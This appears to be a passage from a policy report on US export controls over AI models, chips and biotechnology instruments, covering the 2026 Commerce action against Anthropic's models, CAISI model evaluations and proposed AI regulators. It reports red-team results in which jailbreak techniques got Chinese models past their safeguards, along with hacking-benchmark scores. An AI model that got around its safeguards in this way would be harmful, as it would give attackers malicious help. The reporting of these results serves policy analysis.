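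Because of export law, the remedy also did not match the risk. A way to turn a model into a hacking tool is as useful to a criminal in the United States as to one abroad, but BIS's powers depend on an item reaching a foreign person or place. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationalities, it could have kept serving every American user without fixing the problem.

### Whether using a model is an export

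The Commerce Department described two kinds of export in its June 12 letter: sending the models out of the country and releasing them to a foreign national. Neither naturally describes what happens when someone uses Fable 5. The weights stay on Anthropic's servers, so they don't leave the country in any ordinary sense.

A transaction inside the United States is a deemed export only if it releases technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and neither is having potential access to technology. A Fable user never sees the weights, the source code or the model's design. The treatment of compiled code also suggests that using Fable is not a release. The deemed export rule leaves out compiled code, and although a skilled person can sometimes work backward from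 it to the source code, BIS doesn't treat that possibility as a release.

The government's best reply is to point to distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. If a rival can copy much of a model's ability by using it, access looks more like a transfer of technology. But this argument supports limiting suspicious bulk use much better than it supports banning one foreigner from asking one question.

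Loveless sets out the broader case for the government in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. Export controls have long covered intangible technology, and a leading AI model is the kind of dual-use capability they are meant to govern. If officials believed foreigners could unlock dangerous abilities, they had reason to stop access first and argue about the technical details later. This is a good argument for the government having such a power, but it doesn't show that Congress has granted it.

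Mayer Brown takes the pending Remote Access Security Act as a sign that BIS currently lacks power over remote access. A pending bill is fairly weak evidence, since legislators sometimes want to confirm a power that an agency already has. Five months after the Anthropic letter, BIS still avoided calling the rental of computing power an export, which is stronger evidence that it lacks this power.

Anthropic might also have argued that Fable 5 was outside the EAR because it was already published. Harvard Law Review considers this plausible, since the EAR exclude widely disseminated software. Its weakness is that Anthropic never gave anyone the software. Still, the argument would be awkward for Commerce. If letting a person use Fable 5 releases the model, Anthropic had already released it to the public, and if it doesn't, there was no deemed export to license. Commerce could answer that publication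 normally requires that users be allowed to pass the model on, and Fable 5's users had no right to do so. The argument wouldn't help with Mythos 5, which was never open to the public.

The order had its strongest legal basis for Anthropic's foreign employees who worked directly with the weights, because showing them the weights probably releases technology. Rozenshtein pointed out that this part of the order could have excluded some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Commerce lifted this part for Mythos 5 on June 26 but kept it for Fable 5 until June 30.

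### What ECRA allows without a published rule

Commerce cited two powers in the letter. One comes from section 1758 of ECRA, which covers emerging and foundational technologies. That section lets Commerce impose interim controls, including by notifying an individual company, so the letter was an acceptable form of control. But the power applies to technologies that the government has identified under that section. Although BIS included AI among the examples in its 2018 request for comments, asking the public about a whole field does not amount to identifying two models as essential to national security.

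The other power, in section 744.22 of the EAR, lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will help military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' hacking abilities gave this concern a factual basis, but knows of no precedent for using section 744.22 to require a license for every foreign person. Commerce could reply that a control limited to a few countries would be easy to evade, since a Russian agent can open an account in Toronto, but the same reasoning could justify making almost any control on an online service worldwide.

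The Anthropic directive was new in its breadth. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, by a former State Department legal adviser, explains that Commerce has regularly used is-informed letters for chips and chipmaking equipment, usually to stop sales to particular Chinese customers. Such letters don't normally take a consumer product off the market.

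Commerce didn't rely on ECCN 4E091, although the entry was still in the regulations that June. The entry covered only model weights, and the administration had spent a year telling companies that it wouldn't be enforced. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use ECCN 0Y521, a temporary category for items that don't yet have a permanent entry. BIS would have to publish the technical limits, so every developer would know which models the agency was worried about.

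A company that objects to a letter has limited options in court. Section 1762 of ECRA exempts BIS decisions from the ordinary kind of lawsuit against a federal agency, as well as from the usual comment period. A challenger generally has to show that the agency exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under ECRA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Commerce withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, which left little for a judge to overturn, but it could still send another such letter.

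Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." Rozenshtein likewise thinks that Congress should write the standards if the government intends to switch models on and off.

### The First Amendment

The government could face a constitutional objection if it tried to stop a developer from publishing weights. American courts considered a similar question in the 1990s, when exporters needed a license to put encryption source code on the internet. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a graduate student, sued for the right to publish it. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled that the license requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a demand for official permission before speaking. The court later withdrew that opinion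 to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules in the meantime. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, though the government may still have good reasons to regulate what the code does.

Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code. A programmer can read source code and learn how it works, but nobody writes weights by hand, and a person who read billions of them would learn almost nothing. The better argument is that researchers share weights as they share data, so that others can examine a model, test claims about it and build on it. A court might accept that argument and still uphold a control based on what the model can do. If a law isn't aimed at a message, the government usually has to show that it serves an important interest and doesn't restrict much more speech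 than necessary. A published limit on the weights of a few very dangerous models would have a reasonable chance of being upheld, and a better one than a control imposed by a private letter with no stated criteria, because courts particularly distrust licensing systems that leave officials free to decide as they like.

Using a model raises a different question, since the user wants information. Legion argued that Fable 5 and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from controls under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most US sanctions. That exemption would be an obstacle if the government tried to restrict models through sanctions instead. ECRA has no equivalent clause, but according to Harvard Law Review, the same First Amendment values underlie the EAR's exclusion of published material.

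### Why published weights escape control

The EAR exclude published material, so a developer can publish a model's weights without a license, even if it might need one to give them to a single Chinese company. The Diffusion Rule kept this exclusion, so publishing the weights of even the most powerful model would have removed them from ECCN 4E091.

The practical reason is that a control would come too late. Reddie observes that nobody can contain a file's distribution after thousands of people have downloaded it. Users can also remove the model's safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw the model the way Anthropic withdrew Fable 5.

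Officials therefore have to act before a developer publishes a model's weights. Until then, the weights are subject to the EAR, so BIS could send the developer a letter requiring a license to transfer them to particular foreign companies. Using such a letter to block publication would invite the kind of constitutional challenge that Bernstein brought. Controls on chips, chipmaking equipment and rented computing power avoid that problem and also make it harder for foreign companies to train rival models.

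Chip controls do much less to stop someone from running a published model. Anyone can download DeepSeek's V3, whose 671 billion weights take up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each. An H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so five could hold the whole model, and a standard server has eight. A foreign laboratory could buy one server from a smuggler, or rent one legally, since eight chips are far below the threshold in the November rule. The controls would have some effect on a company that wanted to offer the model to millions of customers, because it would need many thousands of chips.

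## AI tests and security standards in export decisions

Chip designers can look up the limits their products have to meet, but Anthropic had no published limit to check when the Commerce Department restricted its models in June 2026, because officials have no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is. The table shows four kinds of measurement or standard that the government has used or considered using in export decisions.

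| Measure | Example | Who applies it | Effect on an export |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Performance metric | A chip's TPP | The exporter | Decides whether a license is needed and how officials review the application |
| Laboratory test | The check on H200s bound for China | An independent American laboratory | Confirms the figures in the application |
| Security standard | FedRAMP High for data centers | The operator and an outside assessor | Would have helped a foreign data center qualify for more chips |
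| Model evaluation | A test of hacking ability | Government testers, the developer or other outsiders | No published pass mark |

TPP follows from a chip's design, so two competent engineers should get the same number. Assessments of a data center's security or a model's hacking ability depend much more on what the testers look for.

### A security standard for foreign data centers

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have made a security standard part of export law. A company could go beyond its country's chip quota if BIS approved it as a "validated end user". Companies from the United States and its 18 closest partners could apply for a universal status that let them build data centers in most of the world. Companies from most other countries could apply for approval in one country at a time and install the equivalent of about 320,000 H100 chips there by the end of 2027.

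To qualify, a company had to meet requirements for its networks, buildings, staff and suppliers. For cybersecurity, BIS borrowed FedRAMP High. FedRAMP is the program through which federal agencies approve cloud services, and High is its strictest level, for data whose loss could do severe harm, such as police or health records. For a Malaysian company that wanted 100,000 chips, the process would have looked roughly like this:

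1. NIST publishes a catalog of about a thousand security controls. One calls for more than a password at login, and another for monitoring who enters the building.
2. FedRAMP selects more than 400 of them for its High level.
3. The company puts those controls in place and gathers evidence that they work.
4. Officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy and State decide whether to approve the company, and they can inspect the site later.
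5. Sellers then ship chips to the approved data center without applying for a license each time.

BIS avoided writing its own security code, and companies that already sold cloud services to the US government, most of them American, had already done much of the work needed to comply. At the time, a cloud provider normally needed a federal agency to sponsor its FedRAMP application, so a Malaysian operator without American government customers could at best show that it met the same controls. It might already have been certified under ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for information security. But that standard lets each organization choose its controls based on its own risk assessment, so two certified data centers can have quite different protections.

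FedRAMP High also addressed only part of BIS's concern. Its 400 controls protect data from hackers and disloyal staff, but a data center's owner could meet all of them and still rent the chips to the wrong customer. The rule therefore needed separate terms on customers and locations. For instance, a company with universal status had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in the United States and the partner countries.

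No data center had to meet these requirements, because the Trump administration chose not to enforce the rule. Commerce has since set security terms deal by deal. In November 2025 it approved exports of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each to G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia. It attached security and reporting conditions but did not specify them in its announcement. Individual terms may fit each buyer better, but the next buyer can't tell what it would have to do to get the same chips.

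In a memorandum of June 5, 2026, the president directed defense, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry on securing data centers, which could include joint testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The memorandum doesn't make security a condition of export.

### Spreading standards by selling whole systems

A government can also spread the standards it prefers by selling products that already follow them. This is part of the idea behind the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered in July 2025. The program's packages run from chips to finished applications, and sellers must still comply with export controls.

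If Kenya's health ministry buys one of these packages, its programmers will write software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and its auditors will learn the package's security settings. When the ministry needs more chips a few years later, it will probably ask for compatible ones, because rewriting the software could cost more than a cheaper chip would save. If other ministries copy its purchasing requirements, a Chinese supplier will have to match American specifications to win a contract in Kenya, even though no standards committee voted on them.

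The effect is probably stronger for chips than for models. Developers can often replace one model with another fairly easily, and Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run well on American chips. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January. A country could buy American chips and still build its public services on a Chinese model.

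*It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the administration should treat the program as economic statecraft, not as a way of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. Sales figures are a poor measure of whether the program works as statecraft. If Kenya would have bought Nvidia's chips without US government help, the program hasn't changed whose specifications Kenya follows.

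### CAISI's mandate and legal basis

The government's main public tester of AI models began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration announced in November 2023 and placed inside NIST. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. A month later, the Trump administration directed it in the AI Action Plan to evaluate leading Chinese models.

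After the September 2026 order on vocabulary, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies still say "AI", and NIST's website uses both of the center's names.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes a center that leads unclassified tests for risks such as hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons, looks for hidden backdoors in foreign models, and helps NIST staff assist companies with voluntary standards. The center also works to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards". This task fits badly with the others because foreign governments are more likely to trust a testing laboratory that has no stake in the result.

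NIST cites no statute for CAISI. Congress has directed NIST to study how to measure AI and to support voluntary standards, and CAISI's work fits within those general duties. But one Commerce secretary set up the center and another remade it, so a future secretary could presumably close it. CAISI can't stop a release or make a company hand over a model. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the 2025 change but said lawmakers now had to give the center enough resources and authority.

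CAISI gets access to American models through agreements with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024, giving NIST access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other leading developers. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed in May 2026, and CAISI has renegotiated the two older agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

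Developers may give CAISI versions of their models with some or all safeguards removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). When a model refuses a tester's requests, the tester learns about its safeguards but not what it could do without them.

CAISI has no documented role in BIS's licensing decisions, although both are part of the Commerce Department. NIST's description of the center lists the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies as partners, but not BIS. CAISI does have a written agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's main purchasing agency, to support evaluations of AI that federal agencies buy.

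Security researchers at Amazon reportedly made the finding that led Commerce to restrict Anthropic's models in June 2026. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that it remains unclear whether any third party validated the finding. Commerce lifted the restrictions after a review, according to Fox Business. CAISI may have informally advised officials when they imposed or lifted the restrictions, but no rule requires BIS to request or follow CAISI's results.

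### How CAISI tests Chinese models

Most of the evaluations CAISI has published since 2025 are of Chinese models. BIS doesn't license those models, since they aren't American exports, but the evaluations show what a government test of an American model might involve.

The September 2025 evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Lutnick said the results showed that "American AI dominates". The testers also counted how often each model repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. That count is useful to someone choosing a model, but it has little to do with whether a model is dangerous to export.

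For its later evaluations CAISI borrowed a method from school exams, called item response theory. The method treats models as students, and estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers:

Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI then converts ability into a score, where each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) scored the model at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. This 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5 has odds of about 14 to 1, or a 93 percent chance, of solving a task that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving.

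DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was about two months behind the best American models, while CAISI put the gap at about eight months. CAISI's estimate is more convincing because CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance and included private tests that the model was unlikely to have seen in training. But any single figure for the gap depends on how much weight each subject gets. On a private test of rewriting a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent, but on the three mathematics tests the two models were within three points of each other. CAISI gives its five subjects equal weight, including mathematics, where nearly all the leading models now score above 90 percent.

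Tests of hacking ability matter most for export decisions because hacking was the government's stated worry about Anthropic's models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The model must turn each flaw into the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, earned 21.4 percent of the available points, compared with 57.2 percent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of an American model released four months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) separately found that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by four to seven months.

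*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a newer Chinese model. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench but never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, which the best American models did for about half of the flaws. The testers also told it to break into a simulated company network, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models, and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The network had no defenders, so the result may overstate what the model could do to a well-protected company.

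In September 2026 CAISI found another open-weight Chinese model, GLM-5.3, to be better at hacking than its open-weight rivals. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques defeated the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attacks. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, but safeguards matter less in an open-weight model anyway because users can remove them.

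### What tests and standards lack as a basis for law

CAISI's evaluations are tests that a government agency runs under conditions it chose, while companies and other experts negotiate the text of a consensus standard. The two are easy to confuse because NIST is involved in both. The FedRAMP controls are government requirements because they come from NIST and the government imposes them on its suppliers, whereas ISO/IEC 27001 is a consensus standard.

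A test like CAISI's lacks the fixed procedure and pass mark that a legal decision needs, and its results change with the setup. In July 2026 CAISI reported an ExploitBench score of 21.4 percent for GLM-5.2, with a margin of error of about one point, but the joint assessment two weeks later gave the same model 24 percent. The difference hardly matters for a rough ranking, but it would determine whether the model needed a license if BIS required one for models that scored above 22 percent.

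A low score is weak evidence that a model is safe, because a more persistent tester might have drawn out more of its capabilities. Keeping the test questions private prevents developers from training their models to pass, but it also makes it hard for them to challenge a result.

Consensus standards are developed through an established procedure, but they often lack the content that export decisions need. ISO/IEC 42001, for instance, covers how an organization manages its AI systems, so a company can follow it fully and still sell a model that writes effective malware. Committees usually take years to agree on a text, while the leading models change every few months. Committees also cannot decide how much risk the United States should accept from a particular buyer, because that is a political judgment.

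TPP avoids some of these problems because BIS published both the formula and the threshold. BIS might eventually be able to do something similar for models. NIST is taking comments until February 22, 2027 on draft practices for measuring "uplift", meaning how much better people do at a task with AI than without it. If experts settle on a method, BIS could write it into a rule and set its own threshold.

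### The June 2026 order and its unpublished framework

On June 2, 2026, ten days before the Anthropic letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It was a scaled-back version of a draft that he had rejected on May 21, hours before he was due to sign it, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Much of the order concerns the defense of government computers. Section 3, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a system for examining new models:

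- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability.
- Developers can ask the government whether a model they are working on meets that threshold.
- They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
- The government helps them choose those partners, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

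The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may wait longer. Under the order, the NSA makes the decision on the threshold, and the agencies in charge consult Commerce through NIST. The order doesn't mention CAISI, whose testing is unclassified.

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the system voluntary in form but institutionally significant. The Congressional Research Service says the system could have gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. It also warns that a government store of sensitive details about new models would attract hackers.

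Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders still didn't know: which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute also tests American models.

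### Whether export powers made the framework compulsory

Conner argues in the Center for American Progress article that the framework is voluntary in name only, because a developer that has watched a competitor lose its best products in one evening can't freely refuse the government's next request. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 on June 26 at the government's request, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

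Defenders can point to the order itself, which states that nothing in section 3 authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. They can add that Commerce acted against Anthropic over a particular reported weakness before the framework existed, so the department can't have been punishing the company for staying out of the framework. OpenAI agreed to the limited release, which lasted less than two weeks.

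The disclaimer limits only what section 3 authorizes. Section 5 preserves every agency's existing legal powers, including Commerce's powers over exports. The order therefore didn't create a licensing system, but it doesn't stop Commerce from using a letter under export law to get much the same result. One letter and one request are weak evidence of a permanent system. Still, Conner is right about the pressure, and the secrecy prevents outsiders from checking how the government uses that pressure.

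An ordinary export license might protect a developer better than the voluntary framework does. An exporter can look up the control that applies to its product, and officials have deadlines and a process for settling their disagreements. A developer in the voluntary framework has no comparable public rules. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, likewise objects that the order relies on broad executive discretion and is meant to bypass ordinary rulemaking.

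Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that a president may need the power to restrict a model temporarily. He wants Congress to make that power subject to public disclosure and court review. Rasser proposes a new statutory agency to review the security of leading models and order remedies short of a shutdown. Critics of such agencies expect the industry to capture them or presidents to politicize them. Rasser replies that the present system is already vulnerable to both problems, since in June officials acted on one company's claims without a trusted process for checking them.

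### Bills for a regulator in the Commerce Department

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for a frontier AI regulator inside the Commerce Department, according to the news site Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All of them provide for evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. They differ in how much they demand of developers:

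- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, in its revised form, contains no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would station government evaluators inside AI companies. Developers would be liable when their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended, and the government could require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of it would take 18 months to start.

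None of the three has become law. A regulator of this kind could restrict a dangerous model for American users too, which export law doesn't allow. It would still have to choose its tests and decide what result is bad enough to block a release, and under the MONITOR Act it would have to make that decision for every advanced model.

The regulator would also be in the same department as the American AI Exports Program, so the Commerce Secretary would oversee both the officials who can block a model and those who help sell American AI abroad.

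## Biotechnology equipment controls and DNA-order screening

BIS controlled exports of dangerous germs and the equipment to grow them long before it controlled AI chips. These older controls follow lists that dozens of governments agreed on, and they are meant to keep people from making biological weapons. In January 2025 BIS added a control on some laboratory instruments because their data could train AI models for military biology. A separate federal policy covers companies that make DNA to order. Its latest version, from November 2026, assigns NIST to test the software that checks the orders.

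### The Australia Group's lists

The Australia Group is an informal arrangement in which 42 countries and the European Union align their export controls on materials and equipment for chemical and biological weapons. Australia proposed it after United Nations investigators found in 1984 that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran. Iraq had bought many of the ingredients from Western companies. Western governments controlled different chemicals, so a buyer refused in one country could try another.

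The group has no treaty, and its decisions have no legal force until members write them into their own laws. Members, which do not include China or Russia, agree to consult each other before approving a sale that another member has refused.

BIS puts the group's biological lists into the Commerce Control List mainly through four entries:

- ECCN 1C351 names human and animal pathogens and toxins, such as the Ebola virus, anthrax bacteria and ricin.
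- ECCN 1C353 covers genetic elements and genetically modified organisms that carry certain genes from listed pathogens or toxins.
- ECCN 1C354 names plant pathogens.
- ECCN 2B352 covers equipment, such as large fermenters, certain freeze-dryers and chambers for testing aerosols on animals.

The lists change in small steps. For example, BIS gave neosaxitoxin its own line in ECCN 1C351 after the Australia Group agreed to control it (Federal Register, 2024). Neosaxitoxin is a nerve poison that some algae make, closely related to a toxin already on the list. BIS then had to renumber ten other toxins and correct references to them in several other parts of the regulations.

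The entry for genetic elements matters most to companies that make DNA. It covers any gene specific to a listed virus, but it covers a gene specific to a listed bacterium only if the gene is a significant hazard or could make an organism more harmful. The entry includes synthesized genes, so a company in Massachusetts may need a license to mail a short piece of DNA to Toronto, even if it has never handled the virus the DNA is based on. Exports of listed pathogens and genes generally need a license for every destination, while listed equipment needs one only for countries outside the Australia Group.

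Officials review these applications case by case and refuse exports that would make a material contribution to biological weapons.

### DNA synthesizers and their software

ECCN 2B352 also covers some machines that make DNA. A strand of DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called nucleotides, which biologists write as letters. A synthesizer builds a strand from a digital file, and an assembler joins short strands into longer ones. BIS controls a machine if it is at least partly automated and can produce, in a single run, a continuous strand of more than 1,500 letters (about the length of many genes) with an error rate under 5 percent.

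The entry does not cover machines that print only short strands, although a skilled biologist can join the strands by other means. The threshold therefore reflects how much work a machine saves more than what a good laboratory can eventually build.

In October 2021 BIS added ECCN 2D352, which covers software designed for the controlled machines that can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequence data. BIS used section 1758 of ECRA, the slower process that Congress created for emerging technologies. It published a proposal, took comments and got the Australia Group to adopt the same control before issuing the final rule. The entry doesn't cover software that only designs sequences and isn't made for a controlled synthesizer, so it leaves out most AI models for biology.

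### What the January 2025 rule covers

BIS's January 2025 rule created ECCN 3A069 for two kinds of laboratory instruments and ECCN 3E069 for the technology to develop or produce them. BIS previously classified these instruments under ECCN 3A999, which requires a license for only a few destinations, such as North Korea. A Chinese university could then usually buy one without a license unless the university was on the Entity List.

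The first kind includes flow cytometers and cell sorters, which also separate the cells they measure. A scientist attaches fluorescent dyes to a sample of cells, each of which sticks to a different protein. The machine sends the cells past a laser in single file, thousands a second, and detectors record the light each cell gives off. The colors show which proteins a cell carries.

The colors of different dyes overlap. Older machines use filters to give each dye its own detector, while a spectral cytometer records the light from every dye across all its detectors and works out the amounts:

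Light in one detector = (amount of dye 1 × its share of light in that detector) + (amount of dye 2 × its share) + …

Each detector gives one such equation, and the software solves them together. The software generally needs at least as many detectors as dyes, so the number of detectors limits how many proteins a machine can measure at once. With 26 detectors, BIS's threshold, a scientist could in principle use 26 dyes, each either present or absent, to distinguish 2²⁶ (about 67 million) kinds of cell. BIS controls spectral cytometers even if they have fewer detectors.

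The second kind is a liquid chromatography mass spectrometer specially designed for "top-down" proteomics. The instrument separates the molecules in a liquid sample and measures their mass. Proteomics is the study of large sets of proteins. A top-down instrument measures the mass of whole proteins, while most laboratories work "bottom-up", cutting proteins into fragments and measuring those.

Suppose a protein has two sites where a phosphate group can attach, and a bottom-up test finds a phosphate on half of the copies of each site. Either half of the proteins carry two phosphates and the rest none, or every protein carries one. Measuring the fragments may not distinguish these cases, but weighing the whole protein does. The difference can matter because phosphates often switch a protein on or off.

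An exporter can count a cytometer's detectors but has no comparable number for the mass spectrometers. Many high-end instruments can do both kinds of proteomics, so the exporter has to decide whether its product is "specially designed" for one kind. The EAR defines that phrase at length, but two careful engineers could still disagree about whether a particular machine fits the definition.

The exclusion for medical devices applies to both kinds of instrument. To qualify, a device must be cleared, classified or approved for sale by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), or belong to a type exempt from FDA clearance. It must also appear on the list of products that manufacturers file with the FDA.

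The exclusion depends on the machine, regardless of who buys it. An American company needs a license to sell a research cytometer to a cancer hospital in Shanghai, but this control does not apply if the hospital buys a cleared diagnostic model. To stop a military laboratory from buying the cleared model, officials would have to rely on the EAR's separate restrictions on buyers and uses.

### Why BIS was worried about the data

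BIS was concerned mainly about the data the instruments produce, rather than about someone using a cytometer to make a weapon. BIS's *Commerce Implements New Controls to Address National Security Risks Related to Biotechnology* (2025) explains that researchers can use these large, detailed datasets to find patterns that govern how molecules, cells and organisms work. In the rule, BIS warns that a country could use such data to train AI for human performance enhancement, brain-machine interfaces, synthetic materials modeled on living things and "possibly biological weapons".

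BIS's concern would be realized only if a laboratory bought the instrument, collected a useful dataset, trained a model on it and turned the model's results into something a military can use. BIS says that evidence suggests certain countries are pursuing such a strategy, but the rule doesn't cite any particular dataset, model or weapon. The early steps are plausible because AI models for biology depend on large amounts of good data. It is much harder to judge how much a cytometer in particular would help with a brain implant or a new material.

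ECCN 3A069 also doesn't stop a Chinese company from sending samples to a contract laboratory in another country, which could run them on an American instrument and email back the results. The results would usually not count as controlled technology, because they aren't information for making or using a listed item. China does have its own laws on sending human genetic material abroad. BIS later tried to close a similar gap for rented chips.

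### One mass spectrometer and three destinations

Suppose a company in Massachusetts makes a mass spectrometer specially designed for top-down proteomics, and the FDA has not authorized it as a medical device. Universities in Japan, Peru and China each want to buy one. The company also wants to share its production drawings with a partner in each country.

| Destination | The instrument (3A069) | The production drawings (3E069) |
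| --- | --- | --- |
| Japan | No license needed | No license needed |
| Peru | License exception GBS applies | License exception TSR applies if the partner gives a written promise |
| China | License needed, presumption of denial | License needed, presumption of denial |

The results for the instrument match those for the flow cytometer because Japan, like Germany, is in Country Group A:1, and Peru, like Chile, qualifies for GBS. The company can send the drawings to Peru under a second exception, TSR. The Peruvian partner must first promise in writing not to send the technology to China, other countries under a US arms embargo, or a few other places, and not to release it to their citizens. The partner may therefore have to keep the drawings from a Chinese engineer it employs in Lima.

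Neither exception covers China. If BIS approves a sale there, the company must file an electronic export record, which helps officials track where the instruments go.

Under the older general policy for biological items, officials would review an application to send China a gene-length DNA synthesizer case by case. Under the newer rule, they would presume denial for the mass spectrometer, although a synthesizer seems much more directly useful for making a dangerous virus. One explanation is that officials applying the older policy look for a contribution to biological weapons, while BIS wrote the newer rule to slow a rival's military biology as a whole.

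### Comments, foreign competitors and trade effects

BIS estimated that the rule would lead to about 1,170 more licenses a year, or about 4 percent of the roughly 30,500 applications it processed in 2025. It estimated that the paperwork would take about 580 hours, or half an hour per application. That can't include much of the work of classifying a machine, investigating a buyer or answering officials' questions.

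The US-China Business Council (USCBC, 2025), whose members are American companies that do business in China, asked BIS to suspend the rule. It argued mainly that Chinese buyers had alternatives. One Chinese company had already published details of a spectral cytometer with 64 channels, and another had one with 38, both above the 26 at which the American control begins. American makers of mass spectrometers also faced competitors with factories in Singapore, Britain and the European Union, whose products would not need an American license.

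USCBC then asked for narrower changes:

- BIS should drop instruments from the entry when buyers can get equivalents elsewhere.
- A new license exception should cover hospitals, drug developers and medical researchers.
- Officials should review applications for China case by case.
- BIS should confirm that ECCN 3E069 doesn't cover repairs and upgrades for machines that customers already own.

The last request was reasonable, and BIS could easily have granted it. ECCN 3E069 covers technology for developing or producing the instruments, so ordinary repair instructions seem to fall outside it. An upgrade that adds detectors is harder to classify, because it could turn an uncontrolled cytometer into a controlled one.

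ECRA's caution about unilateral controls supports the argument about foreign competitors. Some BIS rules follow Australia Group decisions, but BIS cited no agreement with other governments to match this one. However, a channel count doesn't prove that a Chinese cytometer performs as well as an American one, because sensitivity, reliability, dyes and software also matter. USCBC gave no test results.

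There is little evidence on how the rule has affected trade. USCBC reported that 43 percent of the companies in its member survey had felt the effects of US export controls. Of those companies, 48 percent (about 21 percent of all those surveyed) had lost sales to Chinese competitors and 30 percent (about 13 percent) to other foreign ones. USCBC opposed the rule, and its survey covered export controls on products ranging from chips to software. USCBC also wrote its comment within two months of the rule taking effect, too soon to measure its impact on trade.

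BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule responding to the comments, so the interim rule remains in effect. The agency's export records for these instruments could help show whether American sales to China fell after January 2025, but not whether Chinese laboratories bought equivalent machines elsewhere.

### Proposals to control biological AI models and data

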